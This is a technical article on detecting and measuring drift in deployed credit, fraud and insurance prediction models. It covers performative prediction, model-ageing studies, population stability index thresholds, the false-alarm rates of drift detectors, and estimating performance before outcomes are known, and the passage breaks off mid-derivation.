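*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) defines a model as performatively stable if, by the chosen measure of error, no other model has a lower error on the cases that the first model's deployment produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's error on the cases that its own deployment would produce.

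In the example, the stable prediction is 6%. With squared error, where a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average error for group B is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056. A model that predicted 0% would lead to a 3% default rate and an error of 0.030. That model is performatively optimal but badly calibrated. It scores well because its predictions make defaults rarer. Since squared error ignores interest income, the bank might lose money using this model.

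Retraining until the figures settle therefore doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which methods for finding stable models end up at the one with the highest performative risk. Retraining can also amplify a shock. If a recession raises the fixed part of group B's default rate from 3% to 5%, the default rate first rises from 6% to 8%. The retrained model then predicts 8%, the bank charges more, and the rate climbs through 9% and 9.5% towards 10%, so a shock of 2 percentage points leads to a total increase of 4.

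A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of medical predictions that lead to timely treatment. A bank that offers a payment plan to every borrower with a high risk score may avoid many defaults. The model then appears to overestimate risk, and retraining it on these outcomes could lead it to score similar borrowers as safe, even if the payment plans prevented the defaults. Applicants may also change their own inputs to get a better score, which is closer to an attack.

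The theory is well established, but the interest rate example is only an illustration. A bank has to measure how strongly its interest rates affect defaults in its own portfolio, for instance by varying rates slightly at random among similar borrowers.

### An old model compared with what?

A model's performance can decline because the model is out of date or because the cases have become harder for any model. A chart of one model's performance over time cannot distinguish between these causes. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) therefore compares an old model with a newly trained one on the same recent data. If the new model is no better, replacing the old one with a similar model would not help.

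*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) expresses the same idea as a ratio:

ageing effect = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

The result is the share of ranking power above chance that the older model has lost.

This comparison changes the interpretation of a large drop that *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) reports for card payments. Ozechi trained an isolation forest, which flags unusual transactions without using fraud labels, on the earliest 60% of the data and applied it to four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. The area under its precision-recall curve, a performance measure suited to rare outcomes, fell by 46% between the first and fourth periods. Ozechi also trained a new model on each later period, and all the models declined by 45% to 49%, including the one trained on the fourth period. The later frauds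 evidently stood out less whichever model was used, so the drop is not by itself a reason to retrain.

In the same data, the AUC of a random forest trained on labelled frauds did not fall significantly in any of the four periods, although 54% to 70% of the 376 inputs had shifted. Ozechi also found no evidence of concept drift. With samples this large, a test can detect shifts too small to matter, so the number of shifted inputs is a poor measure of harm.

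A model's starting performance figure may also be too high if the developer split past cases at random into training and test sets. *Beyond IID* (2026) points out that a fraud model tested this way can exploit patterns from the test period that will not last.

### How common is degradation?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four types of model on 32 datasets, simulating thousands of deployments at random dates. They observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, a figure that is widely quoted. The models all predicted quantities, such as temperatures, flight delays and stock prices, so none was a classifier. Some stayed accurate for years, and on one dataset a neural network deteriorated after about a year while a penalised linear regression did not.

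Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data cannot fully explain why models age, which goes further than their evidence. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, but the relationship between that quantity and the inputs could still have changed. A change in the distribution of the inputs (covariate shift) could also have worsened the predictions of a badly specified model without affecting those of a better one.

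Ji and colleagues used insurance records from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to define 1,010 prediction tasks between 2015 and 2020. Their figure was far lower: a new model clearly outperformed one trained a year earlier, across the whole population, in only 9.7% of the tasks. The two percentages measure different things, because Vela and colleagues compared a model's error with its error at launch, which could be years earlier, whereas Ji and colleagues compared it with a newer model after one year and ignored very small differences.

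But when Ji and colleagues searched for groups of patients on whom the older model did worse, they found at least one in 93.0% of the tasks and confirmed the differences on data held back from the search. The 93% doesn't measure how large those groups were or how much harm the older models would have done, but it is a good reason to check performance by segment even when the overall figure is steady.

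### Credit models followed over time

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million LendingClub loans to follow a credit model for nine years. They trained it on loans issued before 2010 and applied it to each year's new loans from 2010 to 2018. They compared this unchanged model with one they recalibrated every year and one they retrained every year on the previous three years of loans.

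| Average over 2010–2018 | AUC | Gap between predicted and observed default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.608 | 3.5 percentage points |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 2.6 percentage points |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 2.5 percentage points |

Applying the ageing formula to these averages shows that the frozen model had lost about a third of the ranking power that retraining would have provided. Recalibration brought the probabilities nearly as close to the observed rates as retraining did, but it did not change the ranking.

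The frozen model's age may not explain the whole gap. The data before 2010 cover only 31 months, when the platform was probably much smaller, so it may have been weak from the start. The experiment also assumes that the outcomes of one year's loans are known before the next year begins. In reality, many of those loans would still have been running, so the yearly updates would have worked less well.

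Ranking aged much less in the LendingClub models of Shoeibi and colleagues, whose calibration had deteriorated. Their AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 below that of newly trained models, an average loss of less than a tenth by the ageing formula. These models were three years old rather than up to nine, and were trained on about 135,000 loans.

The credit models in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* also had somewhat lower AUCs on later borrowers, but their order from best to worst did not change. Together, these studies suggest that a credit model trained on plenty of data can rank borrowers usefully for several years, but its probabilities may become inaccurate much sooner. The evidence is still narrow, since two of the three studies use loans from a single American platform.

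### Fixed thresholds

Small changes in a classifier's scores can matter a great deal when a bank or insurer acts on them through a fixed threshold. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware classifier trained on three months of data, with its threshold set to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless files. Over the following months its AUC never fell below 0.9986, which is almost perfect, but its false alarm rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At the higher rate, a team that checks a million harmless files a month would get 6,200 false alarms instead of 1,000.

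The average also did not show that the classifier was weaker against new threats. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families.

*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that predicted customer churn at a mobile operator. The model met its performance targets for two successive test periods and then missed them. In the second period, the share of flagged customers who left had already dropped sharply, although the model still caught nearly as many of the leavers as before. The population stability index and the rate of missing values did not explain the drop. A fraud team with the same problem would catch about as much fraud as before but spend far more time on innocent customers.

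### Moving a model to a new population

Some of the largest reported losses come from using a model on a different population. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 tasks in which a model trained on one population made predictions for another. Accuracy was lower on the new population in every task, by 1.25 to 34.5 percentage points. In the credit task, which covered home equity loans, the new population had a different level of risk according to an outside estimate, and accuracy fell by 22.6 points.

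These figures do not show how common such losses are, because Gardner and colleagues selected only tasks in which performance changed. Accuracy is also an awkward measure here because it can change with the outcome rate even when the model stays the same. In the example portfolio, a rule that predicts "no default" for everyone is 98% accurate in an average year and 96% accurate in the bad year. Across the 15 tasks, a model's accuracy on the original population and the change in the outcome rate together explained 99% of the variation in its accuracy on the new population.

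A model can perform just as well on a new type of loan. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on LendingClub loans for consolidating debts, which had a default rate of 16.4%, and tested them on loans for paying off credit cards, which had a default rate of 13.2%. The AUC was slightly higher on the new loans for all three types of model, and training on credit card loans instead would have improved it by almost nothing.

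*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common type of shift. Five datasets are too few to support a general rule, and neither the card payments nor the LendingClub loans showed clear signs of such a change, so a bank still has to find out which type of shift it has.

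Later benchmarks have shown that performance loss also depends on the type of model. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that models which predict by looking up similar training cases do very well on randomly split data but lose the most when the test cases come from a later period. Plain neural networks were more robust. *Beyond IID* compared 11 models, including tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many other tables, on 142 datasets. The foundation models were competitive on later data with up to 100,000 training rows, but older methods did better on groups missing from the training data, such as a new country or hospital. A bank planning to use a model in a new country should therefore test it on a country left out of training.

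### Cases from production

All the studies so far replay historical data. Public accounts of models failing in daily use are harder to find and usually contain fewer numbers. Ji and colleagues recount one from the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the model began to give spurious alerts, and the hospital had to switch it off. Citing an earlier article by Finlayson and colleagues, they attribute the failure to changes in the patient population during the COVID-19 pandemic. That explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, unlike the alerts and the shutdown, which were observed. Without alert rates from before and after, nobody can tell how much accuracy the model had lost.

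For mortgage lenders, the pandemic also changed what a recorded default meant. Many American borrowers received forbearance, which let them postpone payments, and Tan warns that this distorted the recorded defaults on loans from 2020 and 2021. If a model seemed inaccurate on those loans, its estimates of the borrowers' risk may have been wrong, or they may have been right but made without information about the relief. When Tan repeated the mortgage experiment on Fannie Mae loans from those years, building economic data into the model helped only a quarter to a third as much as it had in the 2008 crisis.

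Company reports are an even weaker source. Upstart tells its shareholders that its business grows when its models get better at "separating and calibrating risk", meaning discrimination and calibration. But growth also depends on demand, funding and prices. Upstart also changed how it calculates its conversion rate (broadly, the share of enquiries that end in a loan) from the fourth quarter of 2025, and restated the earlier figures. An analyst who compared the new figures with those published before the restatement could mistake the change of method for a change in the business. A bank that buys loans from such a platform should ask for the predicted and actual default rates of each year's loans, measured at the same loan age.

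## Measuring changes in inputs and scores

A bank that approves a loan today may wait a year to learn whether the borrower defaults, but it has the model's inputs and score immediately. Routine monitoring therefore usually compares the inputs and scores of recent cases with those of a reference set, often the data the developers used to build the model.

### The population stability index

The most common measure in banking is the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides a score or an input into bins and compares each bin's share of recent cases, p, with its share of reference cases, q:

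PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so no bin can offset another, and the PSI is zero only if every share is unchanged.

In the example portfolio the two groups serve as bins. When the new sales channel changes the mix from 80/20 to 60/40, the PSI is

(0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6/0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.0575 + 0.1386 = 0.196

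The same calculation for the other shifts, and for the two data faults described earlier, gives these results:

| Change | PSI | Model's estimate of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (new sales channel) | 0.196 | correct |
| Label shift | 0.0001 | 4.9 million euros too low |
| Concept drift | 0 | 5 million euros too low |
| Supplier reports income after tax | 0.196 | 5 million euros too high |
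| Missed payments recorded as zero for half of group B | 0.081 | 2.5 million euros too low |

The shift that leaves the model correct has by far the highest PSI of the three, while the two that make the model understate losses by about a third barely raise it. The supplier's change of definition produces the same PSI as the new sales channel, even though the change makes the model badly wrong, so someone still has to find out why the shares moved.

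A bank can detect more changes by also monitoring variables that the model does not use. In the concept drift case, group B borrowers with temporary contracts, who default more often, went from 4% to 14% of the portfolio, while those with permanent jobs fell from 16% to 6%. If the bank recorded contract type and split group B by it, the PSI would be 0.22 instead of 0.

Banks usually calculate the PSI for the score and for each input separately. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that checking the score alone is not enough, because changes in two inputs may push the average prediction in opposite directions and cancel out. The paper also describes how an input can change for reasons unrelated to risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign,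 every customer gains an extra credit enquiry, and a model that links enquiries to higher risk will score them all as riskier.

### Where the thresholds come from

Many banks sort PSI values into three bands. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual limits to a 1994 textbook by Lewis, *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 indicates a material change that may require a new model. Lewis did not base these limits on how large a shift must be to cause harm, or on how much the PSI would vary by chance.

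Other versions put the upper limit at 0.2. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures for medical AI, uses 0.1 and 0.2, and so does the statistical software company Minitab in *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*. Minitab advises users to consider adjusting the thresholds based on how well they correspond to model performance. This is sensible, but a bank can do it only after collecting outcomes from several periods.

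In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) give a third set of limits, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and attribute them to "extensive empirical validation". The same three figures appear in a well-known rule of thumb for information value, a measure of how strongly an input separates defaulters from other borrowers. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that information value is the PSI formula applied to those two groups. But 0.10 could be a good limit for choosing inputs even if a population change with a PSI of 0.10 doesn't harm a model.

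Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that practitioners use the 0.10 and 0.25 limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. The limits are best treated as a reporting convention that lets a bank compare its models with one another. A PSI of 0.26 is not in itself evidence that a model has become less accurate.

### What the PSI implies about losses

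The PSI does have a mathematical connection to losses, as long as only the mix of cases changes. The derivation starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all bins of p × ln(p/q)

This measure depends on the order of the two distributions. For the covariate shift, it is 0.105 from new to old and 0.092 from old to new. Before rounding, the two add up to 0.196, which is the PSI. The two values always add up to the PSI, because (p − q) × ln(p/q) equals p × ln(p/q) + q × ln(q/p).

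A simpler measure is the total variation distance, V, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. In the example it is 0.2, since a fifth of the portfolio has moved from one group to the other. Pinsker's inequality, which *Help Me Help You* (2024) uses to relate the two measures, states that V is at most √(KL/2). It holds in both directions, so 2V² is no larger than either of the two divergences. Adding the two inequalities gives

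4V² ≤ PSI, and therefore V ≤ ½√PSI

Now suppose that the average loss on a case in each bin stays the same and lies between 0 and L. The growing bins gain a total share of V, which can add at most L × V to the portfolio's average loss. The shrinking bins lose the same share, which can reduce it by at most L × V. A change of mix alone can therefore move the average loss by no more than

L × ½√PSI

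This limit is 0.25 L at a PSI of 0.25 and 0.16 L at a PSI of 0.10. If "loss" means a wrong decision, counted as 1, the error rate could rise by up to 16 percentage points at a PSI of 0.10. A green rating is therefore weak reassurance, even when only the mix has changed.

The limit becomes more useful if the bank knows how much the average loss differs between bins. In the example, the bank can lose 5,000 euros on a single loan, which would give a limit of about 1,100 euros per loan. But the average loss is 50 euros in group A and 300 in group B, and only the difference of 250 matters when borrowers move between the groups. The limit is then about 55 euros per loan, or 5.5 million euros for the portfolio, compared with an actual increase of 5 million.

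None of this applies to concept drift, which can change the average loss within a bin even when the PSI is zero. The limit can also fail if the bins are too coarse, because the mix of borrowers inside a bin may change. Calculating a PSI for each input separately is not enough either. The shares of borrowers with high debt and with low income might each stay the same while far more borrowers have both high debt and low income.

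A bank that has the bin shares can also calculate V directly. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend an "overlapping" statistic, the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the covariate shift it is 60% + 20% = 80%, which is 1 − V. A committee will probably understand "80% of the old and new portfolios coincide" more easily than "the PSI is 0.196".

### How much the PSI varies by chance

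Two random samples from the same population will rarely have identical shares, so the PSI is usually above zero even when nothing has changed. With B bins, N recent cases and M reference cases, it then behaves approximately like

(1/N + 1/M) × a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom

The chi-square variable here is the sum of B − 1 squared standard normal variables, so its mean is B − 1. When nothing has changed, the average PSI is therefore about (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M). Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, credit this result to Yurdakul and Naranjo. With ten bins and 1,000 cases in each sample, the average is 0.018, and the PSI exceeds 0.034 in only 5% of samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu report a simulated average of 0.0183 against a predicted 0.0180. They state a sample size of 500, but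 their figures fit samples of 1,000.

If the reference sample is very large, 1/M is close to zero, and with ten bins the 5% limit is about 16.9/N. That comes to 0.34 for 50 recent cases and 0.0017 for 10,000. It equals Lewis's limit of 0.25 at about 70 cases and the limit of 0.10 at about 170. The traditional limits are therefore too strict for very small portfolios and, as tests of whether anything has changed, extremely lenient for large ones. (Minitab states that the PSI tends to increase with sample size. The part due to chance does the opposite.)

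Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the PSI would reach 0.25, the level at which a bank might rebuild its model. With ten equally likely categories and no shift, it reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 cases and 0.9% of samples of 100. When they introduced a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in more than half the samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. A large sample should give a figure close to the true 0.1, so the low rate in samples of 500 is a failure only if a shift of that size justifies a new model. Potgieter and colleagues, however, see it as a failure to detect the shift.

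Their data from a South African financial institution give a clearer example of a change that the traditional limits understate. A portfolio of 10,000 borrowers had 20 risk categories, each expected to contain 500. Two categories had shrunk to 150 and 170 borrowers, a loss of about two thirds each, but the PSI was 0.106, barely enough for an amber light.

Even after a real change, the measured PSI varies from sample to sample. The true PSI for the covariate shift is 0.196, but if the bank estimates it from 1,000 new loans, the result will usually fall between about 0.145 and 0.255. The same portfolio could therefore be amber one month and red the next.

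Sudjianto and Burakov propose a standard error for the PSI and a test that assumes the PSI divided by its standard error is normally distributed around zero when nothing has changed. That assumption cannot be correct, because the PSI is never negative. The chi-square result is the better guide, provided no bin is nearly empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected cases in each bin and at least 400 cases in each sample.

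If a category disappears from the recent data, the logarithm for its bin is undefined and the PSI becomes infinite. Some formulas leave out empty bins, which ignores the disappearance. Some software replaces the zero with a small number, which then largely determines the result. Merging neighbouring bins avoids the problem, as does using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that compares each sample with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

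For small samples or unusual bins, a bank can simulate its own PSI limit so that it reflects the actual number of cases and bins. In the procedure that du Pisanie and colleagues describe, the analyst draws many random samples the same size as the current one from the reference shares, calculates the PSI of each, and sets the limit at the value that 95% of them fall below.

### Statistical and practical significance

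Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a sample of 100,000 customers in which 50.5% are men, up from 50% when the bank built its model. A test of no change gives a p-value of 0.15%, so if the proportion had not changed, a difference at least this large would arise in only about one sample in 700. The PSI is only 0.0001, and few risk officers would want to be told about such a small change.

Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerated amount, rather than whether anything has changed. Their population resemblance statistic adds up the squared change in each share divided by the old share, and its limits depend on the tolerance as well as the sample size. This is an improvement in principle, but the tolerance they recommend is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the portfolio grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories,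 it is about 0.15 percentage points. In one of their examples, every category held between 4.4% and 5.7% of borrowers, against an expected 5%, and the method indicated that a new model was needed. A bank that wants to ignore harmless changes has to base the tolerance on the financial effect of a change instead.

Forrest and Djurovic weight each change in a segment's size by how much the coefficients of a refitted scorecard would move if that segment grew or shrank. In their example, 21 extra borrowers in a segment of 100 dominated the weighted total, while 10 extra borrowers in a segment of 1,000 contributed almost nothing. The method needs only the new population counts, so it can give an early warning. It assumes that default rates within each segment stay the same, and its weights are approximations that work best for small shifts.

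### Other tests for a change in the inputs

The PSI depends on the choice of bins and usually covers one variable at a time. Several other methods avoid one or both of these limitations.

**The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** compares the cumulative distributions of two samples. At each score, it takes the share of cases at or below that score in each sample, and the test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. In the covariate shift example, the statistic is 0.20 because 80% of the old borrowers and 60% of the new ones are in group A. Continuous scores don't need to be binned, but the values must have an order, so the test is unsuitable for an input such as sales channel. If scores take only a few values, the usual critical values are wrong, and Potgieter and colleagues note that the correct ones depend on the reference distribution.

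**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares all inputs together. The analyst first chooses a function, called a kernel, that measures how similar two cases are. If the samples come from the same population, two cases from different samples should be as similar, on average, as two from the same sample. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between them

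Suppose two borrowers have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 otherwise. For the covariate shift, the three averages are 0.68, 0.52 and 0.56, so the squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. To judge whether this is more than chance, the analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. With a suitable kernel, the method can detect a change in how inputs combine even if each input looks the same by itself, but the result depends heavily on the kernel.

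**Classifier-based tests** train a second model to tell recent cases from reference cases. If it does no better than guessing on cases held back from training, its AUC will be close to 0.5. Under the covariate shift, a classifier that uses only the borrower's group reaches an AUC of 0.60. Analysts can also use the second model to find which inputs distinguish the samples and may be worth investigating first. Many practitioners call this method "adversarial validation", although it doesn't involve an attacker.

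These methods, like the PSI, cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Estimating the model's performance before outcomes arrive requires further assumptions.

### Multiple testing

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each test, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. A bank that tests 14 independent inputs at the 5% level has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false alarm each time it runs the tests. If it tests 40 inputs every month, it should expect 24 false alarms a year.

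The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shift, applies it to a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of K dimensions and raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. For 14 inputs, the threshold is 0.0036. The correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% even if the inputs are related.

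Correcting for 14 inputs makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 new loans, a bank testing only group B's share would raise an alarm if the share moved by about 2.5 percentage points from 20%. With the correction, the share would have to move by about 3.7 points.

Correcting for the number of inputs does not correct for repeated testing over time. A system with a 5% false alarm rate per day will raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days and has a 79% chance of raising at least one.

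### How often detectors raise false alarms

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms using the Adult Income dataset, a standard benchmark of about 30,000 personal records with 14 inputs. For each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data, so any alarm was false. Singh repeated the simulation with five random seeds and tested five detectors: the PSI with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD, a classifier-based test, and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two distributions directly.

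With batches of 50 cases, the PSI triggered an alarm on all 30 days. The sampling formula can be used to check how much of this is due to chance. The predicted alarm days below assume a reference sample of 30,000, independent inputs, and an alarm whenever the PSI of any of the 14 inputs exceeds 0.2.

| Batch size | Average PSI with no change | Chance that one input exceeds 0.2 | Predicted alarm days out of 30 | Alarm days in Singh's study |
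|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.180 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 1.8% | 6.9 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.060 | 0.05% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | under 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The formula explains the result for 50 cases but predicts far fewer alarms than occurred with larger batches. Sparse bins may account for the difference. If a category contains 2% of the reference data, a random batch of 100 cases will include none from that category 13% of the time. If the software then replaces the zero with 0.01%, this bin alone adds 0.105 to the PSI, and two such bins are enough for a false alarm. Singh does not state how the system treated empty bins or combined the 14 inputs into one daily alarm, so the cause remains uncertain.

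The PSI raised no false alarms in batches of 300 or more cases, and Singh recommends it only for batches of more than about 200. The figure of 200 is based on this dataset, with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. A bank that uses more bins or has many rare categories may need larger batches.

The results for the other detectors are harder to interpret. Across all ten batch sizes, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised 11 alarms in 1,500 simulated days. One test a day at the 5% level should have raised about 75, and 14 uncorrected tests a day should have raised many more. Singh describes a substantial reduction in false alarms from the Bonferroni correction, but the tables show identical counts with and without it. Singh also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, which would be right for seven inputs rather than 14. An alarm rate of 11 in 1,500 is about 0.7%, so both sets of results may have used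 the corrected threshold. MMD and LSDD test all the inputs together, so they did not need this correction.

The low false alarm counts therefore don't establish that these detectors are more reliable than the PSI at their usual settings. A detector may also raise few false alarms because it is insensitive. Singh gradually shifted one input, age, by up to 20 years, using batches of 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, the PSI on 84% and the classifier-based test on 46%. MMD missed the shift every day, perhaps because a similarity measure covering 14 inputs dilutes a change in one of them.

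A bank can repeat the no-change part of this experiment on its own system before it relies on the alarms. It would draw random batches from its reference data, each the size it expects in a month, and run the full set of tests on them with the actual bins and alarm rules. Any alarms would be false, and the staff who investigate alarms could use the count to estimate their workload when nothing has changed.

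## Judging performance before and after outcomes are known

Changes in inputs and scores show that a model is receiving different cases, but checking whether its predictions were right requires outcomes. The blind period is the time between a decision and when its outcome becomes known. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, gives typical lengths. Customers report most card fraud within days or weeks, but the record may take 120 to 180 days to become complete. Consumer credit outcomes take 12 to 36 months, and insurance claim outcomes take months to years.

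Bad outcomes tend to become known before good ones. In the example portfolio, a borrower who never makes a payment is more than 90 days late about four months after taking out the loan, but the bank can't confirm that a borrower has not defaulted within a year until the year is over. A default rate calculated after four months using only loans with known outcomes would be close to 100%. The bank therefore has to wait for a whole group of loans to mature or correct for the missing outcomes. Validating and installing a replacement model then takes more time.

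### Why inputs cannot reveal pure concept drift

Suppose that next year 80% of a bank's borrowers are in group A, which defaults at 1%, and 20% are in group B, which defaults at either 6% or 11%. Until the first outcomes arrive, the bank receives the same kind of data in either case. The applications have the same distribution, and so do the scores, because the model calculates them from the applications.

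Any test that uses only inputs and scores must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both versions. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it will detect the concept drift only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. A larger sample or a more sophisticated test cannot change this.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. Even an analyst who knows the old joint distribution of inputs and outcomes and the new distribution of inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only by making assumptions that leave a single possible P(Y|X). Every method of estimating accuracy without outcomes therefore depends on an assumption about the type of shift, and no method works for all types.

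The choice of assumption matters even when the inputs change. Suppose group B's share rises from 20% to 20.4%. Under covariate shift, this implies a default rate of 2.02% and an expected loss of 10.1 million euros. Under label shift, the same rise implies a default rate of 3% and an expected loss of 15 million euros.

Some researchers have tried to detect concept drift without outcomes by comparing the predictions of two models. Solozobov rates this method as moderately able to detect such drift. But if neither model has learned from new outcomes, both sets of predictions depend only on the inputs, so their disagreement cannot reveal a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. A second model trained on more recent outcomes could help, because it would add information about the new P(Y|X).

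The result applies only to the variables the bank records. Data on contract type would have revealed the concept drift in the earlier example, and many real changes affect at least one recorded variable.

### Estimates from the model's own probabilities

If a model's probabilities are right, the bank can use them to estimate the model's performance. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating the four counts in a confusion matrix, the table that compares predictions with outcomes.

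Suppose the bank flags everyone in group B as a likely defaulter. The method then works as follows:

1. Add up the default probabilities of the flagged borrowers. In an average year this gives 20,000 × 6% = 1,200 correctly flagged defaulters.
2. Subtract this from the number flagged, which leaves 18,800 false alarms.
3. Add up the probabilities of the other borrowers. This gives 80,000 × 1% = 800 missed defaulters, and the remaining 79,200 are correctly left unflagged.
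4. Calculate any performance measure from the four counts. Precision, the share of flagged borrowers who default, is 1,200/20,000 = 6%. Recall, the share of defaulters whom the bank flagged, is 1,200/2,000 = 60%.

After the covariate shift to a 60/40 mix, the same steps give 2,400 flagged and 600 missed defaulters, so the estimated recall is 80%. This estimate is correct, and the bank has it before any loans default. After the concept drift, the method still estimates 1,200 flagged defaulters, but the true figure is 2,200.

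The method also produces a confidence interval. For the 1,200 flagged defaulters, the 95% interval runs from about 1,134 to 1,266. The interval accounts only for chance, so a narrow one is not evidence that the underlying probabilities are right.

Kivimäki and colleagues, two of whom work for the monitoring vendor NannyML, tested the method on eight of the TableShift datasets, using samples of 500 cases. Before any shift, the average error in estimated accuracy was below half a percentage point on every dataset. After a shift, the errors were usually larger, and their size closely matched how much calibration had worsened. The largest error was on ASSISTments, a dataset from an online tutoring system, where the model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% but the estimate stayed at about 90%, 31.6 points too high.

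Rare outcomes also make recall hard to judge from a single batch. In the dataset on unemployment, only 3.4% of cases were positive before the shift, so a batch of 500 contained about 17. The average error in recall was small, but the errors for individual batches had a standard deviation of about 9 points. A lender with a 2% default rate would need much larger batches.

Covariate shift can also break the method, because a misspecified model's errors may no longer cancel out in the new population. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on old data often lose calibration when the inputs shift. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) presents a newer method that adapts the calibration to the new inputs before estimating performance.

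Alternatively, the bank can apply the frequency weights described earlier to past outcomes. After the covariate shift, each past group A loan gets a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and each group B loan a weight of 40/20 = 2. The weighted number of defaults is 0.75 × 800 + 2 × 1,200 = 3,000, which is correct. This method doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, but P(Y|X) still has to stay the same. With many inputs, the analyst has to estimate the weights. A common way is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) includes this method in its comparison.

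An estimate of overall accuracy can be right even if the model's probabilities are wrong for the rare outcome that matters. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) explains that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Most calibration methods adjust both classes in the same way, which can leave these errors in place. The paper's tool, which adjusts each class separately and combines several measures of confidence, cut the estimation error by 43% on real-world image classification tasks. Those results may not apply to loans, but a bank can check on past data whether its estimates were right for defaulters as well as for the whole portfolio.

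No estimator is best in general. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of covariate shift in which averaging the model's confidence often beat more complex methods, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

### Estimating the default rate under label shift

Under label shift, a bank can estimate the new default rate from the share of borrowers its model flags. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the method with the example of a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, but one week in January the model flags 5%. The model makes mistakes, so the true rate is probably not exactly 5%, but we can estimate it using the model's past error rates.

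In the example portfolio, the bank flags 60% of defaulters and 19.2% of borrowers who repay. Label shift leaves both percentages unchanged. If the new default rate is q, the share of flagged borrowers is

flagged share = 60% × q + 19.2% × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives

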